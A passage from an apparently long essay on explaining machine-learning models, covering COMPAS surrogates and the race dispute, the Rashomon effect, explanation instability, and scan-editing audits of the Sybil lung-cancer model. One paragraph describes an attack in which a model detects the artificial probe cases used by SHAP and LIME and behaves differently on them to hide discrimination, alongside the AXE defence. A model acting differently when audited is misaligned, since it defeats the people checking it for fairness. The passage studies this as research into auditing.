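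| Outcome model's AUC | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

An error of 2 points is large on this scale. If all ten scores were equally common, always guessing the middle would give an error of about 2.9, so the mimic would explain only about half of the variance in the scores. The error is unlikely to come from an overly simple surrogate, because the random forest, which averages many decision trees and can represent complicated interactions, did no better than the additive models.

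A shortage of data is also unlikely to explain the mimic's error. The original sample had fewer than 7,000 people, but ProPublica's files included another 3,000 with scores and no recorded outcome. A mimic needs only the scores, so Tan and colleagues added these people to its training data. The error fell only from 2.0 to 1.98. When they trained the mimic on 1,000 people, the error rose only to 2.1. They concluded that missing features were a bigger problem than sample size.

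Matching errors must account for some of the shortfall in fidelity, but probably not much. Even if the mimic were wrong by 5 points for each of the 3.75% of people with a matching error, these errors would contribute $0.0375\times25\approx0.94$ to a mean squared error of about 4. Mistakes in the scores could also lower fidelity. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests and the lowest possible violence score. They suspect that someone entered the wrong inputs or left some out, but they can't confirm it.

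Elton's accuracy criterion would not have revealed any of this. ProPublica found that the ten-point score put a random pair of defendants in the right order 66.4% of the time, and equivant describes COMPAS as matching an AUC standard of 0.70. The outcome models reached AUCs of 0.73 to 0.75. These figures come from somewhat different samples and methods, but they give no sign that the surrogate is less accurate than COMPAS, even though it lacks 22 items of information that COMPAS has.

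The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on how risk varied with the number of earlier offences, and with age between 20 and 70. The mimic assigned low risk to people aged 18 and 19, while the outcome model put the youngest at the highest risk. The mimic also assigned women more risk than the outcome model did, and men less. It assigned African Americans more risk than the reoffending data supported, and white people less. Tan and colleagues caution that past discrimination may have biased the reoffending data too. They also list several possible reasons for a difference between the models, including features missing from the data.

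### The test for missing features

To test for missing features, Tan and colleagues compared the errors of the two models. Suppose COMPAS gives extra points for drug use, drug users reoffend more often, and drug use isn't in the data. The mimic will tend to be wrong about drug users' scores, and the outcome model about their reoffending. If $S$ is the score, $O$ the outcome, and $\hat S$ and $\hat O$ the two predictions, the error sizes $|S-\hat S|$ and $|O-\hat O|$ should be positively correlated.

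For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, and two rank-based measures gave intervals between 0.08 and 0.14. For the New York score, the Chicago score and Lending Club's loan score, all the intervals lay between −0.03 and 0.03. The New York result is close to meaningless because that mimic made almost no errors to correlate, but the documentation confirms that the COMPAS result was correct.

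The test can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but doesn't predict reoffending, so a poor mimic with uncorrelated errors doesn't rule one out. If a formula added 2 points for people who live in certain postcodes, and those people reoffended no more often than others with the same record, the mimic would make errors that the outcome model didn't share, and the correlation between their errors would be zero. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this by restricting the test to features that do predict the outcome. This is a serious limitation in an audit for bias, because the auditor is looking for features that raise people's scores for no good reason.

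The test can also give a false alarm if both models are too simple in the same way. Suppose each of two recorded attributes is present in 20% of people, independently of the other. People with both attributes score 8 and reoffend 70% of the time, and everyone else scores 3 and reoffends 20% of the time. Nothing is missing from the data. But additive models without pair terms, fitted by least squares, can't represent an effect that depends on having both attributes, so each makes its largest errors on the people who have both. The correlation between the error sizes is 0.22, about twice the figure for COMPAS. Repeating the test with random forests would guard against this, and the test doesn't require the models to be transparent. Shared simplicity is a weak explanation for the COMPAS result, because the more flexible mimics fitted no better.

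Another weakness is that the method uses the size of the errors but ignores their direction. Suppose a missing feature is present in 20% of people and adds 5 points to the score. In a low-risk half of the population, the feature raises the chance of reoffending from 30% to 70%, and in a high-risk half, from 50% to 90%. The mimic predicts the average score, so it is wrong by 4 points for people with the feature and by 1 point for the rest. The outcome model predicts 38% for the low-risk half, so its error is larger for people who reoffend, and the two models' error sizes have a correlation of 0.33. For the high-risk half it predicts 58%, so its error is larger for people who *don't* reoffend, and the correlation is −0.32. In the whole population these correlations nearly cancel, and the overall correlation is 0.06.

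If we keep the signs of the errors, the correlation is 0.33 in the whole population. This is essentially the Shah and Peters test described earlier, and it seems the better choice here. Since 46% of the Broward defendants reoffended, the outcome model's predictions probably fall on both sides of 50%, so the reported 0.10 to 0.13 may understate the connection. Either way, the size of the correlation is a poor guide to how much is missing.

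### The dispute over race

ProPublica's evidence on race includes a regression, which is a surrogate trained on the score. It predicts whether a defendant scored 5 or more from race, sex, age group, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. With the other variables held equal, their odds of scoring 5 or more were therefore 1.61 times those of white defendants.

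ProPublica reported this as black defendants being 45% more likely to get a higher score. According to the published coefficients, that figure applies to the regression's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences who is charged with a felony and doesn't reoffend. His predicted chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. With five earlier offences, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, a relative difference of 26%.

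Northpointe objected that the regression was misspecified. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it was looking for a relationship between race and high scores that the other factors couldn't explain, and had found one. This claim is narrower than saying that the formula uses race.

Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica modelled age badly. The regression puts everyone into one of three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. If the score falls steadily with age within a group, and the black defendants in that group are younger on average, some of the effect of age will show up as an effect of race. (In a 2018 preprint of their paper, Rudin and colleagues had wrongly stated that ProPublica assumed a straight line for age.)

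To find the real effect of age, they used the raw score, the unrounded number behind the 1–10 score. They assumed that it is a sum of separate terms, that only the two age terms (current age and age at first arrest) can lower it, and that at nearly every age at least one person has the least risky value on everything else. If so, the lowest score at each age shows the effect of age alone, even if the missing questionnaire answers are correlated with age. They plotted these lowest scores against age and found a bent line. The general score fell by 0.056 points per year up to about 33, by 0.033 per year up to about 50 and by 0.021 per year after that. The bend was sharper for the violence score, even though Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula for that score in which age has a constant weight.

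The weakest assumption is the one about the least risky people, because Rudin and colleagues couldn't check it for the two subscales with no recorded items. Few 18-year-olds have finished their education and have a steady job, so the least risky vocational score may be rare at that age. The lowest observed scores would then be too high among the youngest, which could make the line bend even if the effect of age were constant.

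They then subtracted the estimated effect of age from the general score and tried to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. All the models also used age, age at first arrest and criminal history. The table gives the errors in raw points.

| Model | Error without race | Error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
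| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

Including race in the models reduced their error by only 2–3%. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are known. For every model that used race, they had found one without it that was almost as accurate, so an accurate model that uses race isn't proof that COMPAS also uses it.

A small change in error can still go with a noticeable gap in scores, though. Treat race as two groups, let $\delta(A)$ be the average difference in score between members of the two groups with the same recorded attributes $A$, and let $r(A)$ be the share of those people who belong to the first group. With well-fitted models, adding race reduces the mean squared error by

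$$\mathbb E\big[\delta(A)^2\,r(A)\,(1-r(A))\big]\le\tfrac14\,\mathbb E\big[\delta(A)^2\big],$$

because $r(1-r)$ is never more than a quarter. For the linear models the reduction is $0.573^2-0.562^2\approx0.0125$, so the typical gap is at least $2\sqrt{0.0125}\approx0.22$ points. The other models give between 0.20 and 0.25. At 0.056 points per year, 0.22 points is what a defendant under 33 would gain by being four years younger. Whether that is weak is partly a matter of wording, but it is not nothing.

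The objection about age undermines the size of ProPublica's estimate, but it doesn't eliminate the racial gap. Tan and colleagues' mimic could fit any age curve and still showed an effect of race, and race still improved all of Rudin and colleagues' models after they had allowed for age. Rudin and colleagues' other objection seems stronger to me.

 

All the surrogates, including ProPublica's regression and the additive mimic, were fitted to COMPAS scores without the vocational and substance-abuse answers. If those answers vary with race among people of the same age and record, a surrogate will use race as a proxy for them. Suppose a poor vocational result adds one raw point, and 50% of black defendants but only 28% of comparable white defendants have one. Black defendants would then score 0.22 points higher on average, even though the formula doesn't include race. A formula that ignored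 vocational results and added 0.22 points for black defendants would produce the same average gap.

### The developer's reply and later evidence

Two Northpointe researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied to the 2020 paper. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer their main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. The company called the formula in its guide "clearly informal" and wrote that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the score may transform age, as they had conjectured.

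The company also pointed out that the models "without age" in one of their comparisons still used age at first arrest. This is a fair criticism, since the two ages are the same for anyone arrested for the first time. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

The most useful correction concerned criminal history, which had seemed to have surprisingly little effect on the score. Northpointe explained that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the relationship between criminal history and the score became somewhat clearer. Part of the apparent gap in the explanation therefore probably came from recording a listed attribute incorrectly.

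Other replies to ProPublica addressed fairness instead. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant maintains that the scores are equally accurate for black and white defendants, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) concludes that ProPublica failed to show racial bias. Equal accuracy would be relevant to fairness, but it can't show which inputs produced the scores. Later studies of predictive accuracy, such as *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, on a jail in New Mexico, can't show this either.

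### Missing inputs and the role of race

The surrogates showed that ProPublica's data lack inputs that affect the score. Neither flexible models nor more data could reduce the 2-point error, and the errors were correlated. The company's documentation also supports this conclusion.

The surrogate analyses didn't establish whether race enters the score, partly because the question has several meanings. The formula in the practitioners' guide has no term for race, and none of the surrogates gives good reason to think the real formula does. Black defendants do seem to get somewhat higher scores than white defendants with the same recorded age and criminal history. It remains unknown how much of that difference comes from questions about work, education and drug use, and how much from errors in the records or in the surrogates.

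To find out, an auditor would need the questionnaire answers as well as the formula. In 2020, Rudin and colleagues wrote that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent. A published formula would show whether race is an input, but without the answers nobody could calculate how much each question contributes to the gap.

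## The Rashomon effect: why many equally good models leave the mechanism open

Rudin and colleagues found that for every model of the COMPAS score that used race, there was a model without race that was almost as accurate. Breiman had described the general problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) and named it after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's film showing one crime from four conflicting points of view.

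In Breiman's example, an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses only 5 of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Analysts usually report the equation with the smallest error, but many others may have an error within 1% of it. These equations can use quite different variables, so each implies a different explanation of the outcome, and a 1% difference in error is a poor reason to believe one explanation over another.

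### Reliance across a whole set of models

The *Rashomon set* contains all models of a given class whose loss is within a stated tolerance of the best. If $\mathcal F$ is the class, $L(f)$ the average loss of model $f$, $f^*$ the best model in the class and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance, then

$$\mathcal R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}.$$

The analyst chooses the model class and the tolerance, and a broader class or a looser tolerance makes the Rashomon set larger. For most classes, nobody can list every model in the set, so researchers usually train many models and keep those within the tolerance. This sample can miss models that another training method would have found.

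Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much the members depend on a variable. They start with a single model. Shuffling a variable's values among the cases breaks its connection with everything else, and the *model reliance* is the factor by which this raises the error:

$$MR_j(f)=\frac{\text{error of } f \text{ with variable } j \text{ shuffled}}{\text{error of } f \text{ on the original data}}.$$

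A value of 1 means that the model does just as well without the variable's information. *Model class reliance* is the range of this quantity over the Rashomon set, from the good model that relies on the variable least to the one that relies on it most:

$$MCR_j^-=\min_{f\in\mathcal R(\varepsilon)}MR_j(f),\qquad MCR_j^+=\max_{f\in\mathcal R(\varepsilon)}MR_j(f).$$

The range can be very wide if two variables are correlated. In this made-up example, blur and spiculation are measurements of a nodule, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95. A radiologist's suspicion score is half the blur plus half the spiculation, plus random variation with a variance of 0.5. The class contains all linear equations in the two measurements, the error is the mean squared error, and the tolerance is 0.025, or 5% of the lowest error.

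| Prediction | Error | Reliance on blur | Reliance on spiculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half blur, half spiculation | 0.500 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Blur only | 0.525 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Spiculation only | 0.525 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

All three equations are in the Rashomon set. The first two differ by half the gap between blur and spiculation. These measurements are nearly equal, so the mean square of that difference is only 0.025. Model class reliance on blur therefore runs from about 1.0 to 4.7. If the measurements were uncorrelated, it would run only from 1.65 to 2.25. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) analyse linear models with a penalty on large weights and prove that the range of possible weights for a variable widens as its covariance with another variable grows.

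Shuffling blur and spiculation together, though, multiplies the error of every good model in the example by at least 4.1. So the data support the claim that a good linear prediction needs at least one of the two measurements, but they don't show which one a particular good model uses.

Collecting more nodules wouldn't narrow these ranges at the same tolerance, because the errors in the table are already the true long-run errors. More data would justify a smaller tolerance, since a large enough sample can reliably distinguish an error of 0.500 from one of 0.525. If the two measurements were identical, even a smaller tolerance wouldn't narrow the ranges.

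### Three kinds of multiplicity

People often use "Rashomon effect" for three different situations, and each undermines a different claim.

| What is fixed | What can vary | Claim in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The models that fit its labels | "Malignancy depends on the margin, because this accurate model uses it" |
| One network's outputs on the cases tested | The surrogates that reproduce them | "The network uses the attributes that this surrogate uses" |
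| A function, with its output known for every input | The computations that produce it | "The network reaches its answer by these steps" |

A surrogate trained on the true label, such as Hancock and Magnan's classifier, is another model that fits the dataset. Its weights show one way to predict suspicion from radiologists' ratings, but not how a network predicts suspicion.

The existence of other good networks doesn't make a particular network unknowable. If a hospital uses a network with fixed weights, what that network does is a matter of fact, whatever else the hospital could have trained. But the hospital can't infer how the network works from its accuracy or assume that a retrained version will work the same way.

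Training a surrogate on the network's output makes it a model of that network, but many different surrogates may fit the same output. For the network that reads only a scanner mark, a surrogate that uses the mark could have 100% fidelity, and one that uses the spiculation rating could have 98%. *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) describes an experiment in which Lakkaraju and Bastani generated several explanations of one black-box model for bail decisions, all with similar fidelity. Some cited race or gender, which people surveyed had called inappropriate grounds, and others didn't. Participants found the model much more acceptable when the explanation left those factors out.

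Finally, suppose a surrogate takes the same inputs as the network and gives the same output for every possible input. The two are then the same function, so they must depend on the same inputs. A function depends on an input if changing that input alone can change the output. For the lung network, "every possible input" would have to include scans with the mark added or removed, even if no hospital ever produced such a scan.

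### Two ways to add numbers on a circle

We can know exactly which function a network computes without knowing how it computes it. For example, there is more than one way to compute the exclusive-or of two attributes. One way is to check whether at least one attribute is present and then rule out the case where both are. Another is to check for "first without second" and for "second without first", and answer "yes" if either is true. Both give the same outputs for all four combinations, but their intermediate steps differ.

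Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found such a difference in networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face, where $p$ is 12, 9 plus 5 is 2. The networks learned to represent each number $a$ as a point on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number.

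Some networks then added the angles, as when a clock hand moves forward. They did this by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb.$$

The resulting angle, $w(a+b)$, gives the answer directly. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm.

Other networks averaged the two points. The midpoint is

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix}=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\big(w(a+b)/2\big)\\ \sin\big(w(a+b)/2\big)\end{pmatrix}.$$

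All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can read the answer from the line. Each answer gets a pair of opposite slices, which is why this is called the Pizza algorithm. Unlike the Clock algorithm, it has trouble when $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoint then lies close to the centre and it is hard to tell which slice it is in. The networks make up for this by using several circles with different values of $k$, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

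Both kinds of network learn to add correctly, so a surrogate that adds correctly has perfect fidelity to both and can't distinguish them. However, the networks' scores for each possible answer depend on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are in the Pizza algorithm but not in the Clock algorithm. A tester who could see the scores might therefore tell these two algorithms apart without examining the network's internals. Scores wouldn't help a tester distinguish the two ways of computing exclusive-or.

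Small changes in the settings or the random starting weights could change which of the two algorithms a network learned, and some networks ran several procedures in parallel. Zhong and colleagues had to examine the networks' internals to discover this, and even then, more than one description of the internals may fit.

### How much explanations vary in practice

In several studies, researchers have trained many equally good models and compared explanations of their decisions. Elton cites one on networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI scans. Networks trained on different parts of the data were equally accurate, but maps of the image regions that influenced their decisions differed significantly. The maps differed even between networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Elton concludes that the mechanism can differ greatly between equally accurate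 networks. He may be right, but he gives no figures, and an explanation map can change for reasons unrelated to the mechanism.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of the starting weights in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 networks on each of three datasets of measurements and 20 on news articles, with the same data in the same order every time, and kept those within 5% of the best accuracy. The networks' outputs were nearly identical, with an average distance between two networks' predicted probabilities of 0.002 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most cases, though, the explanations of those outputs were very diverse.

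But Müller and colleagues also found that some methods gave different explanations when run twice on the same network. These methods estimate each input's importance from random samples, and one software library's default number of samples was too small for many of the networks. Anyone comparing two networks should first repeat the explanation on one network, and then count only differences between the two that are larger than the variation between those repeated runs.

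Brunet and colleagues controlled for this by using the same random samples for every model, so identical functions would always get identical explanations. For each of three datasets on credit and insurance risk, they trained 1,224 models of three types, from logistic regression to deep networks, and kept the best 36. They also trained 100 copies of the best design that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They then explained the risk predictions for 1,000 people with Shapley values, the basis of the SHAP method. A Shapley value is the change in the prediction when one feature takes the person's actual value instead of a reference value, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

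The table shows how often the explanations for the same person differed between two models, with other applicants as the reference. The top three features count as different if the features themselves differ or if any of their effects differ in direction. A reversal means that at least one of these features raises the risk in one model and lowers it in the other.

| Dataset | Best 36 models: top three differ | Best 36 models: reversal | Random numbers only: top three differ | Random numbers only: reversal |
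|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 79.4% | 36.5% | 51.1% | 2.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 59.9% | 11.1% | 35.6% | 2.4% |
| Safe Driver | 76.6% | 13.0% | 43.4% | 0.2% |

The disagreement in the first and third columns is probably less serious than it looks. If the third and fourth most important features are almost equally important, a tiny change can swap them, and this counts as a full disagreement. A reversal is more serious, because one applicant would learn that existing credit had hurt the application, and another with the same record would learn that it had helped. Reversals are rare among models of the same design but common among the best 36 models on the credit card data.

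The decisions varied less. With the cut-off set to accept half of the applicants, two models disagreed about 4–13% of them. Disagreement between the models' predictions did not reliably identify the people whose explanations would vary. It was essentially uncorrelated with variation in the explanations on two datasets, and weakly to moderately correlated on the third. A bank that checks only whether its models agree on an applicant would miss many unstable explanations.

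Shapley values also require predictions for artificial applicants, who combine some of the real person's features with some of the reference's. If the features are correlated, many of these applicants will be implausible, such as someone with no debt and six missed payments. Some of the variation between models may come from their predictions for these artificial applicants.

Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, measured the Rashomon effect using real driving scenes. Their models predicted what a car would do, such as steer left slowly, from the positions and movements of the objects around it. They used 100 sets of boosted decision trees that performed within 2% of one another and 32 graph neural networks that performed within 5% of the best. For each scene, they ranked about 40 features by importance to each model's prediction and calculated Kendall's $W$,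 which is 1 if all the models produce the same ranking.

The average $W$ was 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks. For $m$ models, the average rank correlation between pairs is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, which gives 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the networks. So the networks' full rankings had almost nothing in common. Agreement on the few most important features was considerably better, and much of the disagreement concerned features that may have had little effect on any model.

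Spieker and colleagues report that the networks' $W$ doubled to 0.14 when they counted only correct predictions, but this could be an artefact. Excluding incorrect predictions leaves fewer rankings to compare, and $W$ tends to rise as the number of rankings falls. For random rankings, $W$ averages 0.5 when there are two and 0.03 when there are 32.

### When the explanation method causes the difference

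None of these comparisons shows directly that two models work differently. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) checks explanations against the models' behaviour. Suppose two models predict house prices, and the most important feature is income in one model's explanation and location in the other's. If this reflects a real difference, changing the income should affect the first model more than the second, and changing the location should affect the second more.

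They trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on red wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. SHAP gave two models different top features in 10–12% of comparisons. In 66–76% of those, the models' behaviour failed the check, which is close to the result for random explanations. So most of these differences apparently came from the explanation method.

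LIME's linear surrogates ranked the same feature first for nearly every model. This could mean that the models rely on the same feature, or that LIME fails to show the differences between them. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb do not determine which. All 16 house-price models were boosted trees, so they may not have differed much.

These results weaken Elton's inference from differing maps to differing mechanisms but don't refute it, since networks can work differently even if a particular method fails to describe the difference correctly. The modular addition networks are better evidence of differing mechanisms, because Zhong and colleagues examined the computations themselves.

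More data tends to reduce the variation. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, trained the best-performing types of model on growing portions of five public datasets. With fewer than 128 cases the SHAP explanations varied widely, and they gradually converged as the number grew. But explanations that agree may still be wrong about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, used simulated data, for which they knew the true effect of every feature. Explanations of very accurate models could still get the direction or relative strength of an effect wrong, mainly because features were correlated.

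Wang and colleagues also found that when equally accurate models had similar explanations, the explanations were more likely to match the true effects, especially the relative strength of those effects. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative. Many researchers skip such checks. Of 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, about 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data.

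### Can a test detect the use of a protected attribute?

An organisation can exploit this variation to make a discriminatory model look fair. SHAP and LIME explain a model by testing it on artificial cases. In 2019, Slack and colleagues devised an attack in which the model decides by race or gender on real cases but uses a harmless feature, the *foil*, when a case looks artificial. Because SHAP and LIME rely on the artificial cases, their explanations present the foil as the basis for the model's decisions.

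*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) claims that its method, AXE, can determine when a model uses protected attributes. AXE tests an explanation by how well the features it names predict the model's output. For each case, it takes the features the explanation ranks as most important and predicts the model's output from its outputs on the real cases most similar in those features. The score is the share of cases predicted correctly. In effect, AXE fits a small surrogate to every case. It uses only real cases, so the attack, which relies on artificial ones, can't fool it.

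Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten combinations of dataset and attack. In all ten, it scored the correct explanation, which named the protected attribute, higher than one that named a foil. The correct explanations scored between 0.955 and 1.000, and the others between 0.680 and 0.765. Of two older measures, which change a feature and record how far the output moves, one failed three of the ten tests and the other failed seven.

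The foils were easy to reject because none of them predicted the model's output well. A close proxy would be a much harder test. For the network that reads the scanner mark, an explanation naming the mark would score 1.00, and one naming spiculation would score 0.98. AXE would still rank them correctly, but by only 0.02.

The ranking can also be wrong. Suppose the network uses spiculation, which it detects perfectly, while the radiologists misrecord it in 10% of cases. With enough similar cases to average over, the correct explanation scores about 0.90. The mark agrees with true spiculation on 98% of scans, so an explanation naming the mark scores 0.98, and AXE ranks this false explanation higher.

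A protected attribute can get the highest score in the same way if it stands in for a feature missing from the data, as race may do in the COMPAS surrogates. AXE can show that a protected attribute predicts a model's decisions, which matters for fairness in itself, but not that the model uses the attribute. AXE uses only real cases, so it can't change the attribute while holding a close proxy fixed to test which one the model uses.

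### Reporting only what all good models agree on

One response to this variation is to report only statements that hold for every good model. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Partial Order in Chaos* with a simulated problem in which the answer depends on two correlated variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in exactly the same way. A third variable has a smaller effect and a fourth has none. They trained five neural networks with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62, compared with a standard deviation of 4.91 in the answer.

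They then compared explanations at a point where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same value and should have been equally important. The average importance across the five explanations was 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$. $x_2$ ranked higher in four of the networks, but $x_1$ ranked higher in the fifth, which had the second-lowest error. Averaging would have hidden this disagreement and led to the false conclusion that $x_2$ was more important.

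Laberge and colleagues would rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$ in importance, and $x_3$ above $x_4$, but would not rank $x_1$ against $x_2$. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered. They prove that any order in it also appears in the rankings that two existing averaging methods produce, so compared with those methods, theirs only removes claims.

This approach can also support conclusions about a particular network. If the network belongs to the class of models and its loss is within the tolerance, then anything true of every such model is true of the network. In the blur and spiculation example, we could conclude that any good linear model relies on at least one of the two measurements, even without examining its internals.

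Both conditions matter. A network that reads scans doesn't belong to a class of models that read ratings, so a consensus among those models proves nothing about the network. The consensus also has to cover the whole set, because a single missing model can overturn it. Laberge and colleagues can cover the whole set for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks. Training five networks can reveal a counterexample to a claim, but even if all five agree, another good network could still contradict them.

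### Whether explanations need to be stable

The disagreement about how much this matters is partly philosophical. Hancox-Li argues that it depends on what the explanation is for. Other models are irrelevant if the aim is to describe one model, for example to find a bug, but an explanation should be stable across equally good models if the aim is to discover real patterns in the world. When several independent methods reach the same result, the result is wrong only if all of them are wrong. If three such methods each have a 20% chance of error, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%.

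That calculation depends on the methods being independent, and networks trained on the same data often aren't. If a scanner mark appears more often in training scans that show cancer, a hundred networks may all learn to use it, and their explanations will agree even though the mark isn't part of the disease. Hancox-Li acknowledges that it is unclear in what sense the members of a Rashomon set are independent. So stable explanations support a claim about the world less strongly than unstable ones undermine it, at least until someone repeats the work on data from other hospitals.

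Rudin sees the number of good models as an advantage, because an expert can choose one that people can understand, or that fits medical knowledge, without losing accuracy. Hancox-Li replies that an organisation could use the same freedom to choose the model with the most presentable explanation. The explanation would be true of that model, but a rejected applicant wouldn't learn that other equally good models would have reached the same decision for different reasons. This is a fair objection to the choice of model, but the applicant can still learn from the explanation why this model rejected them.

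Stable explanations matter even for a single model if the organisation keeps retraining it. Brunet and colleagues point out that an explanation that tells someone what to change is of little use if the next version of the model responds to something else.

An inexact explanation can still be useful. Hancox-Li compares machine-learning models with "phenomenological" models in science, which describe large-scale behaviour without representing its causes but can suggest where to look for them. A surrogate with 98% fidelity is likewise a good guide to the network's output for similar patients, whatever the network's mechanism, and the attributes the surrogate uses are reasonable candidates for an intervention.

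### Elton's argument from double descent

Elton goes further than saying that equally good models leave the mechanism open. He argues that no surrogate or set of human-readable rules will "ever map onto the actual mechanistic functioning" of deep neural networks. His main reason is *double descent*, in which a model's error on new cases falls and then rises as the model grows, then falls again once the model is well past the size at which it can fit all its training data exactly.

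Elton takes this as evidence that networks interpolate smoothly between training examples instead of extracting a few general rules. If a network contains no rules, a surrogate made of rules can't match its mechanism.

The argument has a gap, because double descent describes how error changes with model size, and many kinds of computation could produce the same curve. A network that fits every training example exactly may still have learned a rule, since the correct rule also fits every example when the data contain no errors.

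Elton writes that double descent appears to be universal in machine learning. It occurs even in linear regression, where the coefficients specify the whole computation, so double descent does not by itself rule out a mechanistic explanation.

The modular addition networks are a counterexample to "ever". They were trained on some of the possible pairs and correctly added pairs that weren't in their training data. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input marks 7 as lying between 6 and 8. The networks had to learn the circle, and researchers can describe what they do with it in a few lines of trigonometry. But these are tiny networks trained on a task with an exact rule, so they don't show that a network that reads CT scans has a mechanism anyone could describe so briefly.

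Elton's claim is also hard to reconcile with his own definition of a mechanistic explanation, which only has to capture the network's data transformations approximately. His guess that the vertebra networks look for a bright object above the kidneys would qualify if it were roughly true. It is easier to defend a more modest version of his view, that any short list of rules is likely to miss part of what a lung network does. He cites Lillicrap and Kording's observation that attempts to compress networks into simpler, interpretable models of equal accuracy typically fail on images and language. This is good evidence for the modest version, and it doesn't depend on double descent.

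## Evidence that can narrow down the mechanism

Fitting a surrogate requires only a record of attributes and outputs. The lung network that relies on a scanner mark and a network that relies on spiculation can produce almost identical records, so distinguishing them requires more access to the network. The table orders the further steps by how much access they need.

| Access to the network | What the tester can do | What this adds to a surrogate | What stays open |
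|---|---|---|---|
| Run it on new inputs | Edit part of a scan and compare the outputs | Separates a feature from its proxies | The steps between scan and output |
| Read its internal activity | Measure which units carry information about an attribute | Locates the information | Whether the output depends on it |
| Change its internal activity | Remove or swap an attribute's representation | Tests whether the output depends on it | What else the representation carries |
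| Fit surrogates to its layers | Trace a chain of intermediate steps | Proposes a mechanism in readable parts | Whether the network takes the same steps |
| Control its training | Force the output through named concepts | Fixes part of the mechanism in advance | How the network computes the concepts |

### Editing the scan

Sybil is a neural network that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single low-dose CT scan. Its developers used more than 28,000 scans from a large US screening trial, and other researchers have since confirmed that it predicts well in several populations. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) edited the scans, pointing out that the earlier studies had only observed which outputs go with which scans.

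To remove a nodule, they blanked it out and had a generative model fill the gap. They had trained this model on small cubes from the same trial's scans. Nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lung, so the model nearly always fills a gap with healthy tissue, and it leaves the rest of the scan unchanged. For a scan with several nodules, they produced every combination of nodules kept and removed, ran Sybil on each version, and described the results with

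$$f\approx\mu+\sum_i\phi_i n_i+\sum_{i<j}\phi_{ij}n_i n_j.$$

$f$ is Sybil's risk estimate in log-odds, $n_i$ is 1 if nodule $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\mu$ is the estimate with every nodule removed. Each $\phi_i$ is the effect of nodule $i$, and each $\phi_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having nodules $i$ and $j$ together.

This equation is also a surrogate, with the nodules as its attributes. But the audit fits it to edited scans, in which each nodule is present in some versions and absent from others while the scanner, the patient and everything else stay fixed. The effect of a scanner mark therefore can't be mistaken for the effect of a nodule, as it could be in a surrogate fitted to ordinary scans.

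Suppose the log-odds are −3 with no nodules, −2 with only the first, −2.5 with only the second and −1.2 with both. The first nodule then adds 1, the second adds 0.5, and having both adds another 0.3. The predicted risk rises from 4.7% with no nodules to 23.1% with both, so the nodules account for about 80% of the predicted risk when both are present.

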